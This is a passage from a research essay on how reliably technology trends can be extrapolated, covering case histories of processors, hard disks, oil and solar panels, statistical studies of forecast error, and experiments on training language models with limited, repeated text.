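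Rosenthal added that by 2020 the gap would be 130- to 300-fold if costs fell by 10 to 20% a year. These multiples depend heavily on the choice of trend line. For the gap to grow from 7-fold to 130- or 300-fold in six years, the old trend has to halve costs every year, which is faster than the 30 to 40% he gave. Against a trend of 40% a year from 2010, costs that fall by 20% a year end up 18 times too high in 2020. That is still a very large error, close to the one in Kryder and Kim's price forecast.

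Disk buyers noticed the slowdown early. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Budgeting for Disk Storage, 2010*, which covers budgets up to 2013, reports that density had grown much more slowly since 2008 and that planners could no longer rely on prices falling as they had before. If the slowdown began in 2008, Kryder and Kim published their projection a year after it started.

The Register mentions an earlier prediction that hard disks would move into phones and cameras and push out flash memory. Instead, flash, which has no moving parts, took over much of the market in portable devices.

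### Oil

American crude oil production grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert explained why nobody should extend that curve. The United States produced 100 million barrels in 1903. Ten more doublings would have brought output to 100 billion barrels a year, about twice what the country had produced in total up to 1956.

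Hubbert's alternative started from the stock of oil. Production begins at zero and must return to zero when the oil is gone, and the area under the production curve equals the total amount produced. He put that total at 150 billion barrels, of which 52.5 billion had already come out of the ground. He drew curves by hand and found that almost any plausible one enclosing that area peaked at about 1965. When he added 50 billion barrels, the equivalent of eight East Texas oil fields, the peak moved only to about 1970. The extra oil delayed the peak so little because production was already high and the total also had to cover a long decline.

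US oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and fell to 5.0 million in 2008, according to *United States produces more crude oil than any country, ever* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The peak came at the date implied by Hubbert's larger estimate of the stock, not the estimate he thought most likely. Still, his forecast, made 14 years earlier while production was rising, was within five years of the actual peak.

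Policymakers took some years to accept Hubbert's thesis. In April 1977 the columnist Anthony Lewis wrote that the government had adopted it only very recently (Deming 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*). President Carter then predicted that world oil production could rise for only another six to eight years. Production rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018.

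American oil output began rising again in 2009. Producers had combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure, and could now extract oil from dense shale that had yielded almost none. Production passed its 1970 peak in 2018. It reached 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, and EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 14.3 million for 2027.

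Hubbert's reserve figures covered only oil that producers could extract "by methods now in use". He allowed for better recovery from existing fields, but expected it to slow the decline, not move the peak. He also listed a trillion barrels in American oil shales, which are rocks that yield oil only when heated. The shale that later became important is different because it contains liquid oil that cannot flow out unaided.

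Hubbert noted in his own paper that oil production in Illinois had peaked soon after 1905, declined for about 25 years, and then climbed to a much higher peak in 1940, after prospectors began using the seismograph. His method was still right about the direction of production for more than fifty years, so Deming goes too far in arguing that it had little or no predictive value from the start because Hubbert admitted that a curve could have several peaks. But the method failed badly on the total. Cumulative production had reached 239 billion barrels by 2021, and output in 2019 was more than 13 times what Hubbert's preferred curve gave for that year.

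One of his critics, Richard Gonzalez, wrote in 1957 that even 300 billion barrels might prove conservative. Gonzalez was closer on the total, but nothing in his argument pointed to the 38-year decline. His forecast was therefore the less useful of the two for 1975 and the more useful for 2020.

Official forecasters were slow to see the recovery in US oil production. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the agency's past projections with the 4.47 billion barrels the country produced in 2019.

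| Edition of the outlook | Projection for 2019 (billion barrels) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.21 | −51% |
| 2012 | 2.43 | −46% |
| 2014 | 3.51 | −22% |
| 2016 | 3.35 | −25% |
| 2018 | 3.81 | −15% |

In February 2012 the EIA published an article on how oil from dense rock would raise production, so its staff had recognised the direction of the change within about three years. Yet that year's projection for 2019 was hardly better than the one from 2010, and the 2016 edition, which followed a collapse in oil prices, was worse than the 2014 one. These projections were too low, but the 2019 edition's projection for 2021 was 22% too high, because nobody had foreseen the pandemic.

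In November 2012, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments of mostly wealthy countries, projected that America would produce 11.1 million barrels of oil a day in 2020, including liquids from natural gas. That was 35% more than it had projected a year earlier, according to Rhodium Group's *The IEA Gets Excited about America's Oil Boom* (2012). Writing for the Belfer Center (2012), the oil analyst Leonardo Maugeri noted that he had forecast 11.6 million a few months before the IEA's revision. In 2020, during the pandemic, America produced 11.3 million barrels a day of crude oil alone.

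### Solar panels

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of the total amount produced. This is a learning curve, with total production as its input. It assumes that manufacturers can buy materials at ordinary prices, which they could not do in the mid-2000s.

Most panels use polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. The solar industry had long relied on what chip makers left over. When German subsidies expanded demand from 2004, the surplus ran out, and new purification plants took two or three years to build. The spot price of polysilicon rose from around $30 a kilogram in the early 2000s to more than $400 in 2008. A panel then needed about 10 grams of silicon per watt of capacity, so at spot prices the silicon cost per watt rose from about $0.30 to $4, roughly the price per watt of a finished panel. Manufacturers survived because most bought at lower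 prices under long-term contracts.

Panel prices stayed at roughly $3.50 to $4 a watt from 2004 to 2008. The world's installed solar capacity grew from about 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW) in those years, and those two doublings should have cut the price by 36%. Then the new plants opened, just as the financial crisis and a cut in Spanish subsidies reduced demand. Polysilicon fell below $100 a kilogram in 2009 and below $20 by the end of 2012.

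By 2012 installed capacity was about 100 GW. The learning curve, starting from $4 a watt in 2004, gives a price of about $1.40 for that capacity. The actual price had fallen below the curve, to less than $1, partly because manufacturers had built too many factories. A forecaster who followed the curve and ignored the shortage would have predicted too low a price for 2008 and too high a price for 2012.

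Official solar forecasts concentrated on how much capacity the world would install, and their errors lasted much longer than the shortage. The broadcaster DW reports that in its 2010 outlook, the IEA expected annual additions of less than 10 GW, which implied a total of about 85 GW by 2017. The actual total was 315 GW higher, and the world added almost 99 GW in 2017 alone. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised its starting point in each new edition to match the latest data, then projected constant annual installations. In effect, this gave the growth trend no weight in the forecasts.

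The EIA's projections of American solar generation were also too low, by 46% on average. The agency attributes part of this to its rules, which require the main projection to assume that existing laws don't change and tax credits expire on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended the credits. This is a fair defence of a conditional forecast, but forecasters without such rules also projected too little solar. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* finds that even Greenpeace's projections were consistently too low. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that the world would install 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and by 2021 had raised this to 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Polysilicon was scarce again that year. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025)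 reported that even the IEA's most progressive scenarios had fallen far short.

### What recovered, and when forecasters noticed

| Technology | Break | Original measure afterwards | When forecasters adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | Clock rates flatten, about 2004 | Never regained its old growth | About 2007 |
| Hard disks | Density slows from 2008, price declines from 2010 | Slower growth | Buyers by about 2010 |
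| US oil | Peak in 1970, upturn in 2009 | Passed the old peak in 2018 | 1977 for the peak, 2012 for the upturn |
| Solar panels | Price stalls, about 2004 to 2008 | Fell below the old curve by 2012 | Deployment forecasts still too low in 2019 |

Oil and solar panels recovered on the original measure. In both cases the scarce material was abundant in a form that industry could not yet use, silicon in quartz and oil in dense rock. Companies already knew how to process silicon and needed only to build plants, so that recovery took years rather than decades. Extracting the oil required a new combination of methods, and nobody in 1970 could have predicted when it would arrive.

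Processors and disks reached thermal limits that new factories could not remove. The largest gains then came on related measures, such as total operations per second and flash memory capacity. These gains were very valuable, but they were not interchangeable with gains on the old measures. For example, a program that must run its steps in order gains little from a GPU.

Of AI's inputs, human-written text is most like the oil in Hubbert's forecast. The stock usable with present methods can be counted, but a new method could make other material usable. The supply of AI chips is closer to that of polysilicon, since companies can respond to high prices by building factories. Pretraining loss could stall as clock rates did, while reinforcement learning and inference compute raise capability in other ways. These comparisons do not settle which will happen, but they show why a forecast has to specify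 its measure. For example, "computers will keep getting faster" was a good forecast for graphics in 2001 but a poor one for clock rates.

Specialists knew of a limit beforehand in at least three of the cases. Dennard and colleagues had described the leakage problem thirty years in advance, disk engineers understood that very small magnetic grains are unstable, and Hubbert published an estimate of the limit for oil. This knowledge did not always prevent forecasting errors. The chip committees knew of a limit and still projected clock rates seven times too high, and Hubbert mistook the limit of one set of methods for the limit of the resource.

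The people closest to production or purchasing tended to react first. Intel cancelled its 4 GHz processor in 2004, years before the roadmap listed power as a limit. Official long-range projections were the last to change, and even forecasters who recognised a change of direction could misjudge its size, as the EIA did in its 2012 outlook.

### Why famous cases give no rate of breaks

People remember these four histories because something surprising happened, so they don't show that long trends usually break. If 50 of 1,000 technology trends broke sharply, and writers remembered half of the breaks but only one in a hundred of the other trends, they would recall 25 breaks and nine or ten uneventful trends. Breaks would then make up more than 70% of the famous cases, although only 5% of the trends broke.

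The conclusion also depends on the measure chosen. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing long after 2004, so the chip industry can serve as an example of a trend that failed or of one that held. People who expected growth to continue were wrong about clock rates and disks, while others expected too little growth in solar panels and shale. A writer could therefore support almost any forecasting weight by picking two of the four cases.

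These histories show that a limit can be known for decades and still surprise forecasters, and that a curve can resume after a generation of decline, but not how often either happens. Statistical tests across many technologies try to estimate that, which requires choosing the technologies before looking at how their curves turned out.

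## Statistical tests of trend extrapolation across many technologies

Hindcasting tests a forecasting method on past data. A researcher fits the method to only the earlier part of a record, then compares its forecast with what happened later. Repeating this for dozens of technologies, from every possible starting year, yields thousands of errors, enough to estimate the typical error without relying on a few memorable cases.

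A single test proves little. In one described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, researchers fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the counts up to 2018. Every actual count fell inside the predicted range. But the forecast covered only four years after 44 years of data, and a similar forecast of clock rates made in 2004 would have failed badly.

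### Six laws and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws on yearly costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, from transistors and industrial chemicals to beer. They included every technology for which they could find suitable data, and each record covers 10 to 39 years.

Moore's law, in the general form tested, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, the learning curve used for solar panels, predicts cost from cumulative production. Goddard's law predicts cost from annual production, so progress comes only from economies of scale. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations of these ideas.

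They scored each forecast by the gap between the logarithms of forecast and actual cost. The square root of that gap started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the law, and grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast. With base-ten logarithms, a typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. One of the combined laws, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, fitted past data well, but its errors on data withheld from the fit were so large and erratic that the team dropped it from the comparison. The remaining five laws differed in accuracy about a tenth as much as the technologies did, so knowing that a technology was predictable, as beer was, would have helped a forecaster much more than choosing the best law.

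Moore's and Wright's laws forecast almost equally well for a reason the engineer Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g while cost falls exponentially at a rate μ, then cost is a power law of production with exponent μ/g, and the two laws make the same forecasts. Production did grow roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the database, and Nagy and colleagues note that they had too few exceptions to tell the laws apart. This limitation matters for AI forecasts when inputs run short, because the question there is what happens when an input stops growing exponentially.

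### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a constant drift, μ, plus a random shock, n, whose standard deviation is K:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

This model is a random walk with drift, so a year of unexpectedly high costs raises the starting point for every later year. To forecast T years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds T times the average yearly change over the past m years.

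The error has two sources. Future shocks are unknown, and T of them add T × K² to the variance. The estimated drift is also wrong, since it is an average over m past shocks and therefore has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by T, which adds T² × K²/m. The total is

variance of the error = K² (T + T²/m)

With ten years of data, the variance is 7.5K² at a horizon of five years and 20K² at ten, so the typical errors are about 2.7K and 4.5K. Future shocks account for most of the variance when the horizon is shorter than the record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the slope accounts for most of it, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

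To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies and made 6,391 forecasts, each from only six years of data and up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. They attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that a shock in one year partly carries over into the next. If a fraction θ carries over, the variance becomes

K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(T + T²/m) − 2θ]

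A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well across all twenty horizons. With ten years of data, it raises the typical error from 2.7K to 3.6K five years ahead and from 4.5K to 5.9K ten years ahead.

| Years of data | 5 years ahead, simple | 5 years ahead, corrected | 10 years ahead, simple | 10 years ahead, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2K | 4.0K | 5.5K | 7.1K |
| 10 | 2.7K | 3.6K | 4.5K | 5.9K |
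| 30 | 2.4K | 3.2K | 3.7K | 4.9K |

(These figures take K as known. Estimating it from ten yearly changes makes the typical error another 13% larger, and from five changes about 40% larger.)

Solar panel prices had a drift of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15. With ten years of such data, the central forecast is that the price will fall to 37% of its present level in a decade. The corrected standard error is 5.9 × 0.15, or 0.89 in logarithms, which is a factor of 2.4 in either direction. The range within one standard error of the forecast runs from 15% to 90% of today's price.

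Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it made the formula fit the errors. When they estimated θ from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, which they rejected in tests as too low to explain the errors. The higher value probably also compensates for other problems, including changes of slope, so it still works as an allowance for error but doesn't show that shocks persist to that degree.

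Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. With the corrected formula, this relationship implies that a ten-year forecast is typically off by about half the predicted progress on a logarithmic scale. If ten years of data predict a hundredfold fall in cost over the next ten, the range within one standard error is from about tenfold to almost a thousandfold. Such a forecast is fairly reliable about the direction of change but not about its size.

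Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks in trends separately. Some of their records contain obvious breaks, and their total forecast errors include the errors these caused. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. This finding is the best statistical evidence that long trends deserve substantial weight.

But the sample probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no significant decline over the whole record, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster partway through one of those records could not have known to leave it out. Of the remaining 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the chemical data come largely from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those chemical records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis made the industry's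 main raw material scarce and expensive, so testing extrapolation under a shortage would have required data from the next ten years.

### When the input slows down

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, ought to be more useful than Moore's in a shortage because it includes the input. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested it on 51 technologies by relating yearly changes in the logarithm of cost to yearly changes in the logarithm of cumulative production. It was only slightly more accurate than a trend over time, even though they gave it the true future production figures.

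Cumulative production grows much more smoothly than annual production. If annual production grows by 10% a year on average, with swings of ten percentage points, the growth of cumulative production swings by only about two points. Cumulative production therefore tracks time so closely that a regression can't separate their effects on cost.

Their figures for solar panels show that past accuracy gives little help in choosing between the two methods when growth slows. The yearly noise around predictions was nearly the same, at 0.145 for the experience curve and 0.153 for the time trend. If cumulative production kept growing at its old rate of 0.318 a year in logarithms, both methods would predict that the logarithm of the price falls by 0.121 a year. If that growth rate halved, the time trend would still predict a drop to 30% of the starting price in ten years, while the experience curve would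 predict a drop to 55%.

Trusting the experience curve here depends on production causing the fall in cost, which Lafond and colleagues stress nobody has established. Lower prices also raise demand, so part of the relation may run from cost to production. The evidence from industry does not settle the question. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially, but they also cite an earlier comparison by Stephan Alberth in which experience curves did far better than time trends.

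### Experts against models

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether experts, who may have information that statistical models lack, forecast the costs of six energy technologies better than the models do. They took ranges from earlier expert surveys and ranges that models based on Moore's and Wright's laws would have produced at various past dates, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it.

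Both groups underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was new policies and market changes across the energy sector. But Farmer and Lafond's forecasts tended to overestimate progress slightly at horizons beyond eleven years. So there is no general rule for adjusting an extrapolated trend up or down.

The experts' worst fault may have been overconfidence, since they gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did for most technologies. Expert judgements can also change quickly. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that in 2020, wind specialists expected costs in 2050 to be 50% lower than specialists had predicted five years earlier. Experts have also been far too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor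 of three for several decades.

Models need historical data, however, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that expert judgement is often the only source for emerging technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a promising compromise by Sievert and colleagues. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, and the researchers project its costs from how fast costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

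### How often trends jump

Hindcasts measure ordinary errors well, but a few dozen records of modest length contain little information about rare, drastic events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports a search for such events by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects for advanced AI. The group examined 37 technological trends for sudden jumps ahead of the earlier pace and measured each jump by the number of years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress. It found ten jumps that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress and another five worth between ten and a hundred years.

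About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of more than a century's progress. Since many of the records span centuries, such jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of a trend's history, or at a rate of 1% a decade.

Even that frequency is probably too high for an arbitrary technology. AI Impacts (2019) describes collecting about ninety suggestions of possibly discontinuous changes, many of them from personal contacts and questions on Facebook and Quora. People who answer such questions think of dramatic cases, so AI Impacts (2015) calls the result a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends.

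The same study misses most of what matters to a forecaster concerned about shortages. It counts leaps ahead of trend but leaves out slowdowns, so it would not include the end of rising clock rates or the long decline of American oil. It can also miss a lasting change of slope, which can happen without a jump.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find where progress is fast. If a trend improves by 1% a year, a century of progress is a factor of 2.7, which one good invention can deliver, but if it doubles every year, a century of progress is a factor of about 10^30. Progress on a fast-growing AI measure could therefore change pace drastically without ever producing a jump by this standard. This makes the rate of 1% a decade weak evidence about breaks in AI trends, upward or downward.

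### What to do about a break

In *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that most serious forecast failures come from shifts in the average level or growth rate of a series, and that other faults in a model, such as a badly estimated coefficient, affect forecasts much less.

They advise using methods that recover quickly after a shift. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of a cost, and a new tax then leaves the cost permanently 20% above the line. The line will be wrong by 20% every year. A random walk with drift makes that error only once, because it starts from the latest cost. This may be one reason Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate than a fitted line, especially at short horizons.

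A change of slope is worse, because the error grows with every year of the forecast and noise can hide the change for a long time. Suppose the decline in solar prices halves from 0.10 to 0.05 a year, with K at 0.15. After n years, the standard error of the new average is 0.15/√n, so the change takes 36 years to reach two standard errors. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year, with a K of 0.24. If that rate halved, the change would reach the same threshold in less than four years. Both calculations ignore autocorrelation, which makes the wait longer.

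When a forecaster suspects a break in a trend, using only data from after the break gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the slope. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann, 2007) shows that including some data from before the break can reduce the total error, because the gain in precision may outweigh the bias it adds.

In the random-walk model this is easy to work out. Let n be the years since the break, p the earlier years that the forecaster includes and δ the change in slope. The bias is δ × p/(n + p), and the variance falls from K²/n to K²/(n + p). The older data help if

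δ² < K² (n + p) / (n × p)

When a forecaster has two years of data from after the break and five from before it, including the older five reduces forecast errors on average as long as the slope has changed by less than 0.84K. For solar panels, that limit is 0.125 a year, which is larger than the whole decline of 0.10, so the older data would still help even if the price had stopped falling two years ago. For transistors, the limit is 0.20 a year, and the older data would no longer help if the old rate had halved.

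Farmer and Lafond's tests also support using long windows. Their errors fell steadily as they lengthened the window from 4 years to 16, the longest for which enough of the technologies had data. If slopes had changed often, adding older data would have increased the errors somewhere in that range.

Forecasters still disagree about particular cases. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of orbital launch costs, finds signs of faster learning since 2010. Its central forecast assumes that payload keeps growing at its rate since that year, and that the cost of launching a kilogram falls from $3,800 today to about $300 in 2040 as a result. It also gives forecasts based on growth rates from the past 10 and 30 years, and acknowledges that such projections are arbitrary.

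A forecaster who expects a slowdown but can't date it can damp the trend instead. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed this in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). Their method multiplies the expected change by a factor φ, slightly below one, for each further step into the future:

forecast for T years ahead = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^T) × current yearly change

If the damping parameter φ is 0.9, a five-year forecast contains 3.7 years' worth of progress at the current rate, and a ten-year forecast contains 5.9. The total never exceeds nine years' worth, however long the forecast. Damped trends have done well in forecasting competitions, which mostly used business and economic data over short horizons. Damping would have worsened the forecasts in Meng and colleagues' study, because they were already too cautious. It makes most sense when there is an independent reason to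 expect a slowdown, such as a known limit on an input.

### From cost records to AI

AI records are short, and including many models does not make up for this. In the random-walk model, the average yearly change depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them. Fifty model releases in two years help to estimate K, but they estimate the slope no more precisely than the first and last alone would. With two years of data, the variance of a three-year forecast is K² (3 + 9/2), or 7.5K², the same as that of a five-year forecast from ten years of data. Developers also replace benchmarks when models solve them, so forecasters must either use a shorter record or splice different tests together.

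When a technology's yearly improvement is large compared with the noise in its data, as it was for transistors, a break in the trend shows up within a few years, and older data lose their value sooner. A forecaster should therefore be more willing to abandon an AI trend than a solar panel trend.

According to Lafond and colleagues' error formula, the slope of an experience curve becomes more certain the more the growth of the input has varied, and in industry it hardly varies. An AI developer, by contrast, can train models across a thousandfold range of compute in a few weeks while keeping the method and data the same. This separates the effect of compute from the passage of time, which the 62 industrial records could not do for production. The near tie between Moore's and Wright's laws in those records therefore does not carry over to AI. A scaling curve from controlled experiments deserves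 more trust than an industrial experience curve, at least while the conditions of the experiments hold. A time trend for AI deserves no more trust than one for chemicals, and it usually covers fewer years.

Loss also has a floor, while the costs in these databases had no apparent one. A random walk in the logarithm of cost can fall indefinitely. To use the same model for loss, a forecaster has to apply it to the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. The two fits to the Chinchilla experiments disagree about the size of that part because they put the floor at 1.69 and 1.82. If a model's loss on that text fell from 1.85 to 1.83, it would have lost an eighth of its reducible loss under the first fit and about three fifths under the second. The same measurement could therefore mean that most of the possible progress remains or that little does.

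Forecasters of S-shaped growth have a similar problem with ceilings. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) develops and validates a method for forecasting technologies that spread along such curves. Its 90% interval for world solar electricity generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range. INET Oxford, which produced much of this research, is now extending it to the spread and performance of AI.

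## Training experiments with limited data

Researchers can create a shortage of text by training models on a small, fixed collection while increasing compute, then compare the results with what the same compute achieves when text is plentiful. The histories of oil and solar panels don't allow such a clean comparison, because demand and methods changed along with supply.

### Training on the same text again

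The obvious response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. They kept the form of the Chinchilla equation but replaced its count of training tokens with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant R*, which the team estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With that value, four passes over the data are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. The multiple rises to 10.5 for 16 passes and 14.9 for 40, and it cannot exceed 16 however long training continues.

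Repeating training data a few times worked almost as well as using new data. A model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. Beyond about 16 passes, the benefit of further repetition shrank quickly.

Under this formula, loss levels off when data runs short, and extra compute then neither helps nor hurts. In some runs, however, the loss rose partway through training, which Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged their formula could not describe. They expected suitable regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages a model from memorising its training text, to prevent this.

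### When extra compute raises the loss

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best model they could train on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, their 300-million-parameter models improved for several passes through the data and then got worse. Larger models barely helped. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, meaning they learned details of the training text that do not recur in other text. The best loss with these settings was 3.75.

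The team then raised the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about thirty times as high. With weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes tuned for each model size, the loss fell smoothly again:

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. So there was again a usable scaling curve, with a floor of 3.43 for this amount of text.

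Ensembling lowered the floor further. The team trained several models on the same text, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the text, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat 3.43, the predicted floor for a single model of any size. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) suggest that ensembling helps because averaging reduces the random variation between models that makes errors grow late in training, so each model can train for longer before it starts to get worse.

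Kim and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely many models of unlimited size and estimated a loss of 3.17, which the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. That figure comes from fitting curves to the estimated floors of other curves, so the gain from models they trained is more reliable. Their best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the ordinary recipe with 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found nearly the same exponent for every recipe, which suggests that the multiplier stays roughly constant as text grows, although they tested only an eightfold range.

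An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one. To avoid this, the team used distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. They trained a single new model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of its size without distillation, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

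Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters, each for about 16 passes over the data, still takes about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. A single pass over the same text, using a model with Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to training tokens, takes about one 11,000th as many. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes almost six years to increase 11,000-fold, so a frontier developer could adopt such a recipe only gradually.

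### Putting a price on each repeat

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm from overfitting to the equation itself. In its simplest form, their version is

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla equation with every repeated token counted as new. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. P measures how badly a given training recipe overfits. A longer version, with four fitted constants in the penalty, fit the experiments better. In that version, each additional repeat adds a larger penalty than the one before, so beyond a certain amount of compute it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes.

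Researchers tested the equations by giving each one the same budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, then training the model it predicted would be best.

| Equation | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

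(The losses are the logarithms of the perplexities they report.)

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting extra compute into more passes over the data ahead of larger models. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement between the two analyses to the Chinchilla constants, which the earlier team had borrowed from another group's runs on the same web text. The borrowed constants explained only 71% of the variation among the earlier team's own single-pass runs. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99%, and with them the two analyses agreed. Even a change of software and text processing can therefore make a borrowed scaling curve misleading.

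Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but it also made models worse when they saw each token only once. With 250 million unique tokens, the stronger setting was predicted to help only above about 3 × 10^18 operations. A forecaster who knows only comparisons made with plentiful text would therefore miss that the losing recipe can be better once text is scarce. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that even Lovelace's configurations are suboptimal because the team kept its training settings fixed across scales.

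Qin and colleagues kept the idea of effective data but let the ceiling R* depend on the model's size and on how much text it has per parameter. Their equation has three regimes for a model of a given size. Training is compute-bound while further passes over the text still lower the loss, data-bound when more repetition no longer helps and only new text would, and model-bound when text is so abundant that only more parameters would help. The compute-bound regime shrinks as models grow, because larger models gain less from repeated text.

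Whether the ceiling is fixed or shrinks makes a large difference at the frontier. With the constants that Qin and colleagues fitted, repeats are worth at most about four extra copies of the text for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but only about a fifth of a copy for the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model with 15 trillion tokens. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, unlimited repetition would then lower the larger model's loss by 0.002, compared with 0.020 under the older fixed ceiling of 15 copies. A reduction of 0.020 is almost as much as a tenfold increase in compute would give with enough text.

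Neither number is reliable so far outside the range of the experiments. When Qin and colleagues fitted the equation to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models of up to 600 million, the typical error was about 8%. That is larger than the 5% difference between the best and worst choices in the table above, though they regard the result as a clean transfer. Two teams using different equations found that repeating data helps large models less, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. By Qin and colleagues' extrapolation, four passes is the right number only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters.

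Shortage also exposes the weakness that Barkeshli and colleagues criticised in the Chinchilla equation, whose terms for parameters and text do not interact. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the difference in loss between having 100 million and 400 million unique tokens widened as models grew, because a small model cannot make use of the extra text. They proposed an equation that couples the two inputs:

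L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The coupled equation builds on Michaud's theory that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. Its constant ρ sets how abruptly the bottleneck shifts from parameters to text. Fitted to runs with up to 300 million unique tokens, the equation predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form and 0.033 for Muennighoff's. It also fitted Kim and colleagues' independent experiments best. The equation has passed only a short extrapolation, but its improvement over the other two forms is large.

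### Paraphrases and other substitutes

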